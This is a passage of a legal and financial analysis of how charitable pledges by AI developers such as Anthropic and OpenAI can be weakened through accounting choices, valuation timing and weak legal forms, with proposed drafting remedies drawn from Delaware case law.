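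One affiliate's accounts may therefore be a poor guide to the whole business. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which sells Claude across Europe, had turnover of €308.4 million and an after-tax loss of €78 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026). A 5% pledge would have produced €15.4 million if based on turnover and nothing if based on profit. A sales subsidiary's profit depends heavily on what it pays the rest of the group for the product, and the group sets that price within the limits of tax law. There is no evidence that Anthropic shifted profit here. Payments within a group cancel out in its consolidated accounts, which is a good reason to base a pledge on those accounts.

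Consolidated accounts still miss much of what happens in companies the developer only partly owns. If Larch moved a product earning $60 million in profit into a joint venture and kept a 49% stake, its accounts would normally include $29.4 million of that profit and none of the venture's revenue. Losses pass through in the same way. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cut its net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. Someone promised a share of Microsoft's profit would have received less because OpenAI was spending heavily on AI.

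Shifting profit between years matters most when a pledge has an all-or-nothing trigger. Suppose Larch owes 5% of its operating profit in any year when that profit reaches $90 million. It expects $100 million this year and next, so it would owe $5 million each year. By delaying the start of some contracts, it moves $20 million of profit from December into January. It then earns $80 million this year and owes nothing, and earns $120 million next year and owes $6 million. Over the two years, Larch owes $4 million less on the same total profit.

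Brackets like those of the Windfall Clause prevent this trick, but they reward a company for evening out its profits. Suppose Larch owed 5% of any annual profit above $90 million. If it earned $60 million one year and $120 million the next, it would owe $1.5 million, but if it could record $90 million in both years, it would owe nothing.

A company may record a large cost all at once without intending to manipulate its profit. Many of Anthropic's staff hold stock awards that depended on the IPO, so the company recorded no expense for them beforehand. If it had completed the offering at the end of June, it would have had to record $2.9 billion at once, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic listed in November, so the catch-up cost falls in the fourth quarter of 2026. Delaying the listing until January would have moved that cost into 2027 and changed how much a profit pledge would have paid in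 each year.

Depreciation gives managers another choice. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. If Larch buys $300 million of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $50 million a year. If it decides they will last only three years, the cost is $100 million a year, and its operating profit drops from $100 million to $50 million. After three years the cost disappears and profit rises to $150 million. Under a flat 1% pledge, Larch would pay the same total over six years, but more of it later. With a trigger at $90 million, it would owe nothing in the first three years.

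Honest companies disagree about how long such equipment lasts. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five starting in January 2025, partly because AI was developing so quickly. It estimated that this would cut its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. That same month, Meta lengthened the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. An outsider would struggle to prove either estimate wrong.

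### Suppliers that are also investors

In a circular deal, an investor puts money into a company and gets it back as payment for goods or services. AI developers make many such deals because the firms that sell them computing power are rich and want large customers. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Of the seven buyers Zinner counts in the private sale beside the IPO, five already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. One of them, Broadcom, bought about $1 billion of stock. It also supplies Anthropic with equipment and offers financing to help pay for that equipment.

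A deal like this can shrink profit if the two sides overprice both the shares and the chips. Suppose a chip supplier pays $100 million for 1.6 million new Larch shares, which would fetch $80 million on the open market. In return, Larch pays the supplier $100 million for a year's use of chips that it could rent elsewhere for $80 million. Neither side gains overall. But the extra $20 million that Larch pays is a cost, while the extra $20 million it receives is investment, which doesn't count as profit. Larch's operating profit falls by $20 million, so a pledge of 5% of that profit pays out $1 million less.

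The same deal makes a share pledge look more generous. The supplier paid $62.50 for each $50 share. If Larch is unlisted and journalists use that price to value the company, a pledge of 5 million shares seems to be worth $312.5 million, although $250 million would be closer to the truth.

There is no sign that Anthropic's suppliers did this. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as the IPO offered. The price therefore did not depend on friendly suppliers. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights over Anthropic don't show that any of them has put pressure on it. Chip makers have an ordinary reason to invest in a customer that might otherwise buy from a rival. Still, these relationships make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a price is fair.

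When Anthropic's value rises, its investors also report a profit. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon's filing for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion. Anthropic had its $66.3 billion net loss in the same quarter, mostly because of the same rise in value. If both companies had promised 5% of pre-tax profit, Amazon would have owed about $2.5 billion on a gain it hadn't turned into cash, and Anthropic would have owed nothing.

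### Net profit as a contract defines it

Managers of a listed company usually want to report high profits, because investors reward them for it. This protects anyone whose payment depends on the published figure, since understating it would also lower the share price. The protection disappears when a contract uses its own definition of profit, because investors never see the resulting figure.

Hollywood studios have used such definitions for decades. Art Buchwald, a newspaper humorist, sold Paramount a story idea in 1983. In 1990 a Los Angeles judge ruled in *Buchwald v. Paramount* that the studio had based *Coming to America* on that idea, which entitled Buchwald and his producer, Alain Bernheim, to a combined 19% of the film's net profits. The film had taken about $288 million at the box office, but under Paramount's contract it had a net loss of about $18 million.

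The contract let Paramount deduct much more than it had spent. Paramount added 15% to the cost of production for overheads, whatever its actual overheads were, and charged interest on the inflated total. In a second ruling, the judge found several of these terms unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. He awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000 in 1992. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed his reasoning. In 1994 another Los Angeles judge rejected a similar challenge by two producers of *Batman* in *Batfilm Productions v. Warner Bros.*, so a charity that signs a bad definition of profit can't count on a court to repair it.

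Larch could also avoid paying through its definition of "net returns". It promises 5% of net returns, defined as revenue minus all its costs and a 10% distribution fee paid to its own sales department. On revenue of $1 billion, its costs are $900 million, which already include the sales staff's salaries. The fee takes the remaining $100 million, so net returns are zero and Larch owes nothing. Because the fee stays inside the company, Larch still reports an operating profit of $100 million to its shareholders.

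### Evidence that managers bend profits around thresholds

In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (1985), Paul Healy tested whether bonus plans influence accounting. He studied 94 large American companies whose plans paid managers no bonus unless profit reached a floor. Some plans also set a ceiling above which extra profit earned no extra bonus. Healy reasoned that when profit was below the floor or above the ceiling, managers would push some of it into a later year, when it might earn them a bonus.

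Accruals are the accounting entries that separate reported profit from cash received. They can raise or lower this year's profit without any money moving. One study included 447 company-years for bonus plans with both a floor and a ceiling. Accruals reduced profit in 91% of the years below the floor and 90% of those above the ceiling, compared with 54% of the years in between.

Part of this pattern could have arisen without any scheming. A company in a bad year often has to write off unsold goods or unpaid bills, which produces both negative accruals and low profit. Healy's sample also had only 22 company-years below the floor. In *Additional Evidence on Bonus Plans and Income Management* (1995), Gaver, Gaver and Austin isolated the accruals that managers could most easily choose. They found that managers below the floor tended to raise profit, which looks more like smoothing profit than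 saving it for a later bonus. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan used confidential data on actual bonuses in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings* (1995). They confirmed that managers held profit down at the ceiling but found no such effect at the floor.

The ceiling is the better comparison for a pledge, because a manager who has reached it gains nothing personally from reporting another dollar of profit, much like the owners of a developer that has to give the next dollar away. The ceiling is also the part of Healy's finding that has held up best.

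Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They asked what a company might do if it was about to miss a profit target. About 80% of the executives said it would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. About 40% said it would record revenue in the current quarter rather than the next if the rules allowed either, and only 8% said it would change an accounting assumption.

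Only about one executive in ten answered the survey, and the answers concerned a hypothetical case. The survey also took place soon after the Enron scandal, when few executives would have wanted to admit to accounting tricks, so the 8% may be too low. If the answers are roughly right, auditors would miss the more common methods, because a company that delays a project or cuts its advertising has nothing false in its books.

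Dichev and the same three researchers later asked 169 finance chiefs of listed companies how often other companies misrepresent their results. The chiefs' average estimate, reported in *Earnings Quality* (2013), was that about a fifth of companies do so in any given period, by about 10% of earnings per share. These are guesses about other people's conduct, but they give a drafter a rough sense of scale. For Larch, a 10% misstatement would be $10 million, enough to lower reported profit from $100 million to a $90 million trigger.

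All these studies concern managers protecting their bonuses or share prices. Nobody has tested whether developers manipulate reported profits to avoid keeping a charitable promise, since almost no developer has yet had to keep one out of profit. The evidence supports avoiding all-or-nothing triggers, but it doesn't show how much money recipients would lose under them.

### Valuing shares before a market exists

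Promises of stock avoid most of these problems with profit, but they require a way to value the shares. Anthropic's shares had no public market price until November 2026. Protos calculated a price of $71.43 a share by dividing the $2 billion expense for the employee donation match by the about 28 million shares that Anthropic issued.

Anthropic rounded both numbers, so this figure is approximate. Protos gives a range of $69.52 to $73.35. If Anthropic rounded the expense to the nearest $0.1 billion and the shares to the nearest million, the true figure could be between about $68.40 and $74.50.

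The matching plan lets its administrator determine the value "in good faith". Appraisers of unlisted companies usually start from the price in the latest funding round, compare the company with similar listed ones and estimate its future cash flow. They often then subtract a discount because the owner can't easily sell. Anthropic's board applied one, though its size is not public. A 15% discount would reduce $84 to $71.40, and a 25% discount would reduce it to $63.

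Other prices from the same year were far apart:

| When | Source of the price | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Offer to buy shares from insiders and others | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | $58.90 |
| 30 September 2026 | Donation match | $71.43 |
| 9 October 2026 | Nasdaq Private Market's estimate | $85.10 |
| 18 November 2026 | IPO | $83.00 |

The low September value did not cost charities anything, because the match depends on how many shares employees give. It affected only the expense that Anthropic reported, which would have been about $2.3 billion for the same 28 million shares at the IPO price. A developer that wants to report a small charitable expense therefore benefits from a low valuation. But if Anthropic had promised "$2 billion of stock", it would have benefited from a high valuation, because it would have owed 34 million shares at May's price and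 only 23.5 million at the October estimate.

Private funding rounds tend to overstate value. Newspapers usually multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, even though new investors often receive extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold. Suppose Larch's newest investors pay $50 for shares with such a right, while an ordinary share is worth $40. A newspaper would value a charity's 5 million ordinary shares at $250 million, but they are worth $200 million. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American startups with reported valuations of at least $1 billion and estimated that these valuations were on average 48% above fair value.

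An IPO replaces the board's judgement with a price that anyone can look up. It also shows how rough the earlier estimates were. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz recount that guesses at Anthropic's value had ranged from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 per share. The company sold its shares for $83 on 18 November, and they closed at about $97 on 19 November.

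Once shares trade on a market, the only choice left in valuing them is the date. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026), and at $126 on 4 December. A promise of $1 billion in stock would have taken 12.1 million shares on the first date and 7.9 million on the second, so a donor free to choose the date could have given about a third fewer shares.

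Company insiders seem to time their gifts of stock to get the largest tax deduction. In *Deductio ad Absurdum* (2009), David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, studied large gifts of stock by the chairmen and chief executives of listed companies. These insiders often gave just before the share price fell sharply. The pattern was stronger for gifts to their own family foundations, and some of these donors appeared to have backdated their gifts.

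### What the headline totals contain

TechCrunch's widely repeated estimate that Anthropic's IPO could send $156 billion to charity leaves out the founders. Based on the published share counts, it assumes a share price of about $95. The roughly 1.64 billion shares behind the estimate were worth about $136 billion on 25 November and $206 billion on 4 December, although nobody had promised anything more in between.

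Anthropic's own figure, roughly 20% of its shares, includes the founders' pledge but not employees' own donations of stock. The table combines all four parts at the IPO price. The share count for employees comes from TechCrunch's dollar estimate and is less certain than the others.

| Part | Shares | Value at $83 | Position in early December 2026 | What could still reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
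| First 5% for the fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Promised, with no published date of transfer | Anthropic's board and the fund's directors |
| Founders' 80% | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Pledged by seven people | Each founder's decision |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Some donated in August | Each employee's decision |
| Company's match | About 550 million | $46 billion | About 28 million issued | Employees who give less than they pledged |

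Very little of the $156 billion has reached a charity. Employees would have had to give between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on the matching rate, to earn the 28 million matching shares. Their gifts and the matching shares therefore total at most about 56 million, or 3.4% of the shares that make up the $156 billion. Some of those 56 million may now be in donor-advised funds.

The 20% figure is also hard to reproduce. The fund, the founders' pledge and the match come to about 2.75 billion shares. That is 16% of the 16.9 billion shares Anthropic seems to have used to calculate the fund's 5%, but 21% of the 13.1 billion outstanding after the IPO. Anthropic may have used a different share count, or expected its match to grow. The 5% and 20% in the announcement may be percentages of different totals, although readers will naturally assume the total is the same.

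A founder's pledge can also shrink. Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO for $280 million, according to IBTimes UK. If a pledge covers 80% of the stock a founder still owns on the day of giving, each founder's sale reduced their pledge by $224 million. There is no sign that the founders mean to exclude this money, but a personal pledge should cover the proceeds of any shares sold after it was made.

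The four parts add up to $248 billion, a fair estimate of how much might be given if everyone does what they have said and the price stays at $83. This total should always be stated with both conditions. For someone planning next year's research programme, the useful figure is the number of shares that charities already own and may sell.

### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can remove much of its own discretion by tying the pledge to lines in its audited consolidated accounts. Companies have their accounts audited once a year, and Anthropic's interim figures for 2026 were unaudited, as Rijo notes, so recipients would have to wait until the following spring. Auditors also check only whether a company has followed the accounting rules, which could allow it to depreciate the same chip over either three years or six. To limit this discretion, the pledge can fix the main accounting choices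 on the day of signing. Larch would then have to keep a second calculation under the old choices, which takes staff time and becomes more artificial as the business changes.

Applying the percentage to three years of combined profit makes most timing tricks ineffective. Moving $20 million from December to January doesn't change the total if both months fall within the same three-year period. But recipients have to wait longer unless Larch makes provisional payments each year and corrects them at the end.

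A revenue floor guarantees a payment even in years without profit. Larch could promise 5% of operating profit or 0.25% of revenue, whichever is greater. In an ordinary year it would owe $5 million from profit, and adding costs could never lower that below $2.5 million. Under the same formula, Anthropic would have owed about $41 million for the first half of 2026, despite its operating loss. But developers that are truly losing money would have to pay when they can least afford it. Letting them postpone the payment for a year or two, with interest, seems a reasonable compromise. The pledge must also specify whether revenue includes the cut that cloud platforms keep.

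A pledge cannot list every trick, so it needs a general rule against avoidance. Larch's could read: "If a main purpose of any transaction or accounting change is to reduce the amount owed, Larch will calculate the amount as though the transaction or change had not happened." But purpose is hard to prove, and such a broad rule can cast suspicion on ordinary business. Narrower rules avoid arguments about motives in most cases. Larch can agree to include its share of the revenue and profit of any company in which it owns at least 20%, and to count purchases from its investors at market price. The second rule will be hard to apply when a supplier sells chips that nobody else makes, because there may be no market price.

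For unlisted stock, the developer and the recipient can each appoint an independent valuer and use the average. This means paying two fees and waiting several weeks, and valuers who hope for more work have a reason to please whoever hired them. Promising a number of shares, adjusted for stock splits, avoids the need for a valuation. Once the company is listed, a dollar promise can use the average closing price over 30 trading days that the parties chose in advance. The recipient then bears the risk that the price will fall before the shares arrive.

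The developer should also publish the calculation itself. Suppose Larch has shortened the life of its chips and overpaid a supplier that owns some of its stock. Its reported operating profit falls to $30 million, and 5% of that is $1.5 million. Under the rules above, it would have to publish something like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating profit in the audited accounts | $30 million |
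| Add the effect of shortening the life of chips from six years to three | $50 million |
| Add the amount paid to the supplier above the market price | $20 million |
| Base for the pledge | $100 million |
| 5% of the base | $5 million |
| Revenue floor, 0.25% of $1,000 million | $2.5 million |
| Amount owed | $5 million |

Larch's rivals and other suppliers would learn something from the third line about what the company pays for computing power. Larch could reasonably combine the two adjustments into one published figure of $70 million and show the details only to an independent accountant.

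## Making the pledge binding

Larch can publish a calculation showing that it owes $5 million and still not pay. Whether it must pay depends on who can sue it and whether it can change the terms on its own.

### Six legal forms, from weakest to strongest

The table starts with the form that is easiest to undo. It is based on Delaware law because Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations.

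| Form | Who can sue | Who can change it | After a merger | In insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nobody | Whoever made it | The buyer owes nothing | No claim |
| Board policy | Almost nobody | The board | The new board can drop it | No claim |
| Charter clause | Stockholders | The board and stockholders together | Can disappear | Creditors come first |
| Contract with a named charity | The charity | Both sides together | The buyer usually inherits it | The charity shares what is left with other unsecured creditors |
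| Warrant | The holder | Both sides together | Depends on its wording | Usually worthless |
| Completed transfer to an independent charity | The charity, or the state attorney general on the public's behalf | Nobody on the donor's side | The charity is paid like any other stockholder | The shares may be worthless, but money from earlier sales is usually safe |

Elon Musk's promise to give SpaceX shares to American children is a public statement. In October he offered each child one share, and by 25 November the offer had grown to two, one from him and one from the company, according to Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026). SpaceX limited its part to "currently active" Trump Accounts, of which there were almost 70 million, so a few million children may get nothing from the company. No child could have sued over either version, and Musk can revise the offer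 again before his own shares are due in June 2027.

A statement in a prospectus has a little more force, because investors can sue if it is false. But they can recover only their own losses on the stock, and lawyers word these documents defensively. For example, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes this line from Anthropic's prospectus: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

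A board policy is firmer only because the directors have to meet to repeal it. If Anthropic's board resolved to grant its fund every 2% step, a later majority could reverse that decision.

To change a charter, a company's founding document, the board must propose an amendment and stockholders must approve it. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they and the board could remove an ordinary clause without anyone else's consent. A merger can also erase a clause. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would have erased their rights, but only because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A developer can make a charter clause much stronger by giving a charity one special share with a veto over changes, provided the terms of the veto include those words.

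A contract is usually more binding, because the charity can sue and the company can't amend it alone. However, courts don't normally enforce a bare promise of a gift, so the charity should promise something in return. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death, but paid $1,000 early and then cancelled the rest. In 1927 New York's highest court ruled for the college, reasoning that the college had taken on a duty to name a fund after her when it accepted the $1,000.

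If another company merges with Larch, it normally takes over Larch's contracts. If it only buys Larch's technology and hires its staff, the pledge remains with Larch, which no longer has a business. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its models without buying the company. A pledge should therefore become payable on a deal of this kind as well as on a merger. It is harder to protect a pledge against insolvency. If Larch failed owing a charity $5 million and other unsecured creditors $95 million, with $20 million to divide, the charity would get at most $1 million.

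Even a contract that survives a merger may be hard to enforce. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2022 it sold the Israeli business over the board's objections, and the lawsuit that followed ended in a settlement. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, treats the episode as a warning for companies whose mission guardians can override investors (reported in Fortune, 2026). The only companies that have ever had such guardians are Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

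A warrant, such as the one the OpenAI Foundation holds, is also a contract, but the company fulfills it by issuing new shares, so it can't claim that it lacks the cash. The holder needs protection in case the company is sold before it issues the shares, such as a right to the same price per share as other shareholders.

A completed transfer is the hardest kind of commitment to undo, though a bankruptcy court can reverse a gift that a company made while insolvent. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the charity Effective Ventures agreed to return about $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation.

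The recipient's independence matters as much as completing the transfer. Anthropic wholly owns its fund, so moving shares into it is not a completed transfer in this sense. Suppose the fund sells 100 million shares at $83 and holds the $8.3 billion in cash. If Anthropic then went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the cash ahead of any displaced worker, because the fund would be one of Anthropic's assets. A buyer of Anthropic would also acquire the fund. Anthropic could avoid both problems by giving the shares, or a trust over them, to a charity it doesn't control.

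### Whether directors may give profits away

Delaware's corporation statute expressly allows donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes", though stockholders might still object that directors shouldn't give away the company's money. If they sue, the court will presume under the business judgment rule that the directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. To overturn a gift, a stockholder has to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the gift, or show that the gift was wasteful.

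The gift must also be reasonable in size. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), Delaware's Court of Chancery upheld a company's gift of stock worth about $528,000 to a foundation. The court used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, then 5% of taxable income and now 10%, as a guide.

O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this law and the small expected cost to argue that directors may sign the Windfall Clause. The argument is sound for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the sums grow. Under their illustrative schedule, a firm would owe more than 10% of its pre-tax profit once that profit passed about $2.3 trillion, and 24.5% at $15 trillion. No Delaware court has approved corporate giving close to that scale.

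Signing the clause early helps protect the firm's directors, but only if the clause is a valid contract. The later payment is then a debt, so a court should judge the directors by what they knew when they signed. They have less protection if they sign when a windfall is already likely.

The reasons directors give also matter. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, whose two controlling owners had adopted a takeover defence to keep the site serving its community after their deaths. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down because directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly reject the aim of increasing its value for stockholders. A conventional company that signed the Windfall Clause would therefore have to point to some benefit to itself.

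A public benefit corporation doesn't need that justification, since its directors must weigh the public purpose anyway. The statute protects their decision about how to balance competing interests if they are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. This protection is broad enough to also cover directors who give nothing. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the form is meant for cases like Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the directors could hardly refuse such a high offer even if they distrusted the buyer. A public benefit board could turn down a bidder who refused to honour the company's pledge.

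Three of the founders reportedly help to direct Anthropic's fund, so a stockholder could also argue that they have a personal interest in how the $70 billion is spent, even if none of it goes to them. An informed vote by the other stockholders would be a good answer to that objection, unlike a vote that the founders carried with their special share.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Under Delaware law, only stockholders who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's IPO price, 2% of the company would have cost more than $20 billion, but about 24,100 shares were enough to reach $2 million.

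Beneficiaries can't bring such a suit. The statute provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Otherwise, anyone in the world could sue a company that promised to benefit humanity, and many of them would want opposite things. That is a fair reason to exclude the public, but it leaves enforcement to stockholders, who would have to spend their own money suing to make the company give away more of its wealth. A few philanthropic investors might do so, but courts have hardly tested these suits, so the outcome would be uncertain.

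A drafter should therefore not count on benefit status to enforce a pledge, and should give a named charity its own contract.

### The Anthropic founders' 80%

In January, Anthropic's seven founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge in the company's October filing is for 80% of their personal Anthropic equity, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which cites Fortune. This wording might exclude cash from shares they have sold and anything else they own, which the January promise would cover. The filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and sets no dates or recipients. The founders may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other charitable vehicles.

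Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reported on 29 November that no money had yet been distributed under the pledge. The first gift may come from Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. CNA's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* cites a source who told Reuters that he would donate to Trump Accounts. Six days later, Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions* still described a "large gift" as yet to come. If the seven hold equal stakes, Brown's 80% was worth about $16 billion at the IPO price, so a $1 billion gift would be about 6% of it. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, by contrast, can no longer take back the Anthropic stake they moved into a nonprofit.

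Some evidence suggests that the founders are sincere. Dario Amodei was a student in 2010 when he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective causes. Takvim counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the group's members. But giving a tenth of a salary is a much smaller test of sincerity than giving away $16 billion, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder who later went to prison for fraud, was also a member.

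The main argument for making the pledge irrevocable is that circumstances change people's plans. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of the Giving Pledge's original American signers had grown by 283% in 15 years. Much of their giving went to private foundations, which may hold it for decades. Other people may also press a signer to withdraw. Fore relays reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that Bill Gates would give the money to "left-wing nonprofits". A founder may also divorce, go bankrupt or die, and a former spouse, creditors or heirs may not share the founder's intentions.

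However, a founder who locks in recipients today may choose badly. Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions* argues that donors are entitled to decide how, when and for whose benefit they give, though it also asks how much they have irrevocably committed. U.S. tax law gives founders a reason to spread out their gifts, because it caps each year's deduction for gifts of appreciated stock at a fraction of that year's income.

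A founder keeps a say over the special share as long as he or she still holds 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the IPO. All seven founders could give away 98% of their stock and together still direct 50.1% of the general vote, so fear of losing control of the company is not a good reason to wait.

These objections mostly concern the recipients and the timing, so the founders could bind themselves to the amount alone. Each could sign a contract with an independent charitable trust to hand over a tenth of the pledged shares every year for ten years, including the proceeds of any sold in the meantime. The founder could still recommend which charities the trust supports. Each has pledged about 193 million shares, so each would transfer about 19 million a year. If the founders intend to give the stock away, they would lose little by signing, and the public could rely on the pledge for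 the first time.

### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

No public official can go to court over the founders' pledge, but one could already do so over OpenAI's nonprofit. A charity must use its assets for its stated purposes, and the state attorney general enforces that duty on the public's behalf. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

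The terms they accepted that October mostly concern control and safety:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- OpenAI must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of major changes in governance.
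- OpenAI promised California that it would stay in the state.

If OpenAI breaks these terms, either official can sue. They can ask a court to block a transaction or to remove Foundation directors who misuse charitable assets. But they have small staffs and many other duties, and voters may replace them with someone less interested. They also can't choose the Foundation's grants. The published terms set no minimum for the Foundation's yearly giving, so its slow progress towards the promised $25 billion doesn't break them.

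The charitable commitment only partly held under commercial pressure. The nonprofit kept control and received a very valuable stake, though it would probably have lost control if nobody had been able to sue. It gave up its claim on profits above the cap when investors wanted that claim removed and both officials chose not to fight the removal.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman "stole a charity" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring.

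On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The harm therefore had to come after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, and the jury found that Musk had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

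Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described an appeal there in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The May judgment stands unless a higher court reverses it, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI behaved lawfully, because the court never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

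OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. A donor who wants such a commitment should put it in the gift agreement, with a right to sue if the charity breaks it. If the charity changes its structure slowly, it is hard to tell when the time limit for suing starts, so the agreement should also require written notice of any major change and count the time limit from that notice. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 extend the time limit to as much as 20 years.

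### When the payer can avoid the trigger

Courts have dealt with promises like these in company takeovers. A buyer sometimes agrees to pay part of the price, called an earn-out, only if the business later reaches a milestone. Because the buyer now runs the business, it can often decide whether that happens, much as a developer can influence whether its pledge falls due.

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached certain milestones. Johnson & Johnson promised to put as much effort into the robots as into its own priority devices, and not to let the cost of the milestone payments influence its decisions. After the purchase it made Auris's main robot compete against one of its own, then combined the two programmes. Auris's former owners sued in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson*. In September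 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had breached the contract and committed fraud, and awarded the former owners more than $1 billion.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in January 2026 but reversed one part. The contract tied a milestone to one kind of approval from the Food and Drug Administration. When the agency required a different kind, the lower court held that the duty of good faith, which courts read into every contract, covered that kind as well. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the problem and written a term for it.

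Sellers with weaker wording have lost. QinetiQ, a defence company, bought a business for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if the business's revenue grew enough. It agreed not to act "with the intent of reducing or limiting" that payment. In *Lazard Technology Partners v. QinetiQ* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had to prove QinetiQ acted at least partly to avoid paying. Proving that QinetiQ knew its decisions would reduce the payment was not enough, and the sellers got nothing more.

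Larch's general anti-avoidance rule applies when "a main purpose" of a transaction is to reduce the payment, and it has the same weakness. Charities are also in a worse position than Auris's owners, who had $2.35 billion at stake and no prospect of another payment from the same company. A laboratory that depends on Larch for future grants may decide not to sue over the current one.

Suppose Larch promises a charity 1 million shares when sales of its new coding model reach $500 million a year. These terms would deal with the problems in the cases:

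1. **Effort.** Larch will give the model at least as much computing power, staff and marketing as it gives its other main products of similar promise.
2. **Motive.** Larch will not take the cost of the pledge into account in any decision about the model.
3. **Replacement.** If Larch renames the model, merges it with another or moves its customers to a successor, the successor's sales count.
4. **Sale or abandonment.** If Larch sells the model, licenses it exclusively or stops offering it before the milestone, it will transfer half of the shares within 30 days.
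5. **Representative.** An independent representative may inspect Larch's records and sue for the charity. Larch will set aside $2 million for this purpose when it signs.

The fourth term is somewhat harsh on Larch, which might have good reasons to drop the model. Requiring half the payment is a compromise, since requiring all of it could push Larch to keep a bad or even dangerous product on the market, and requiring none would reward Larch for giving up just short of the target. The fifth term copies the Auris deal, in which Fortis Advisors, a firm that specializes in representing former owners, sued on their behalf.

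### When a firm promise funds the wrong thing

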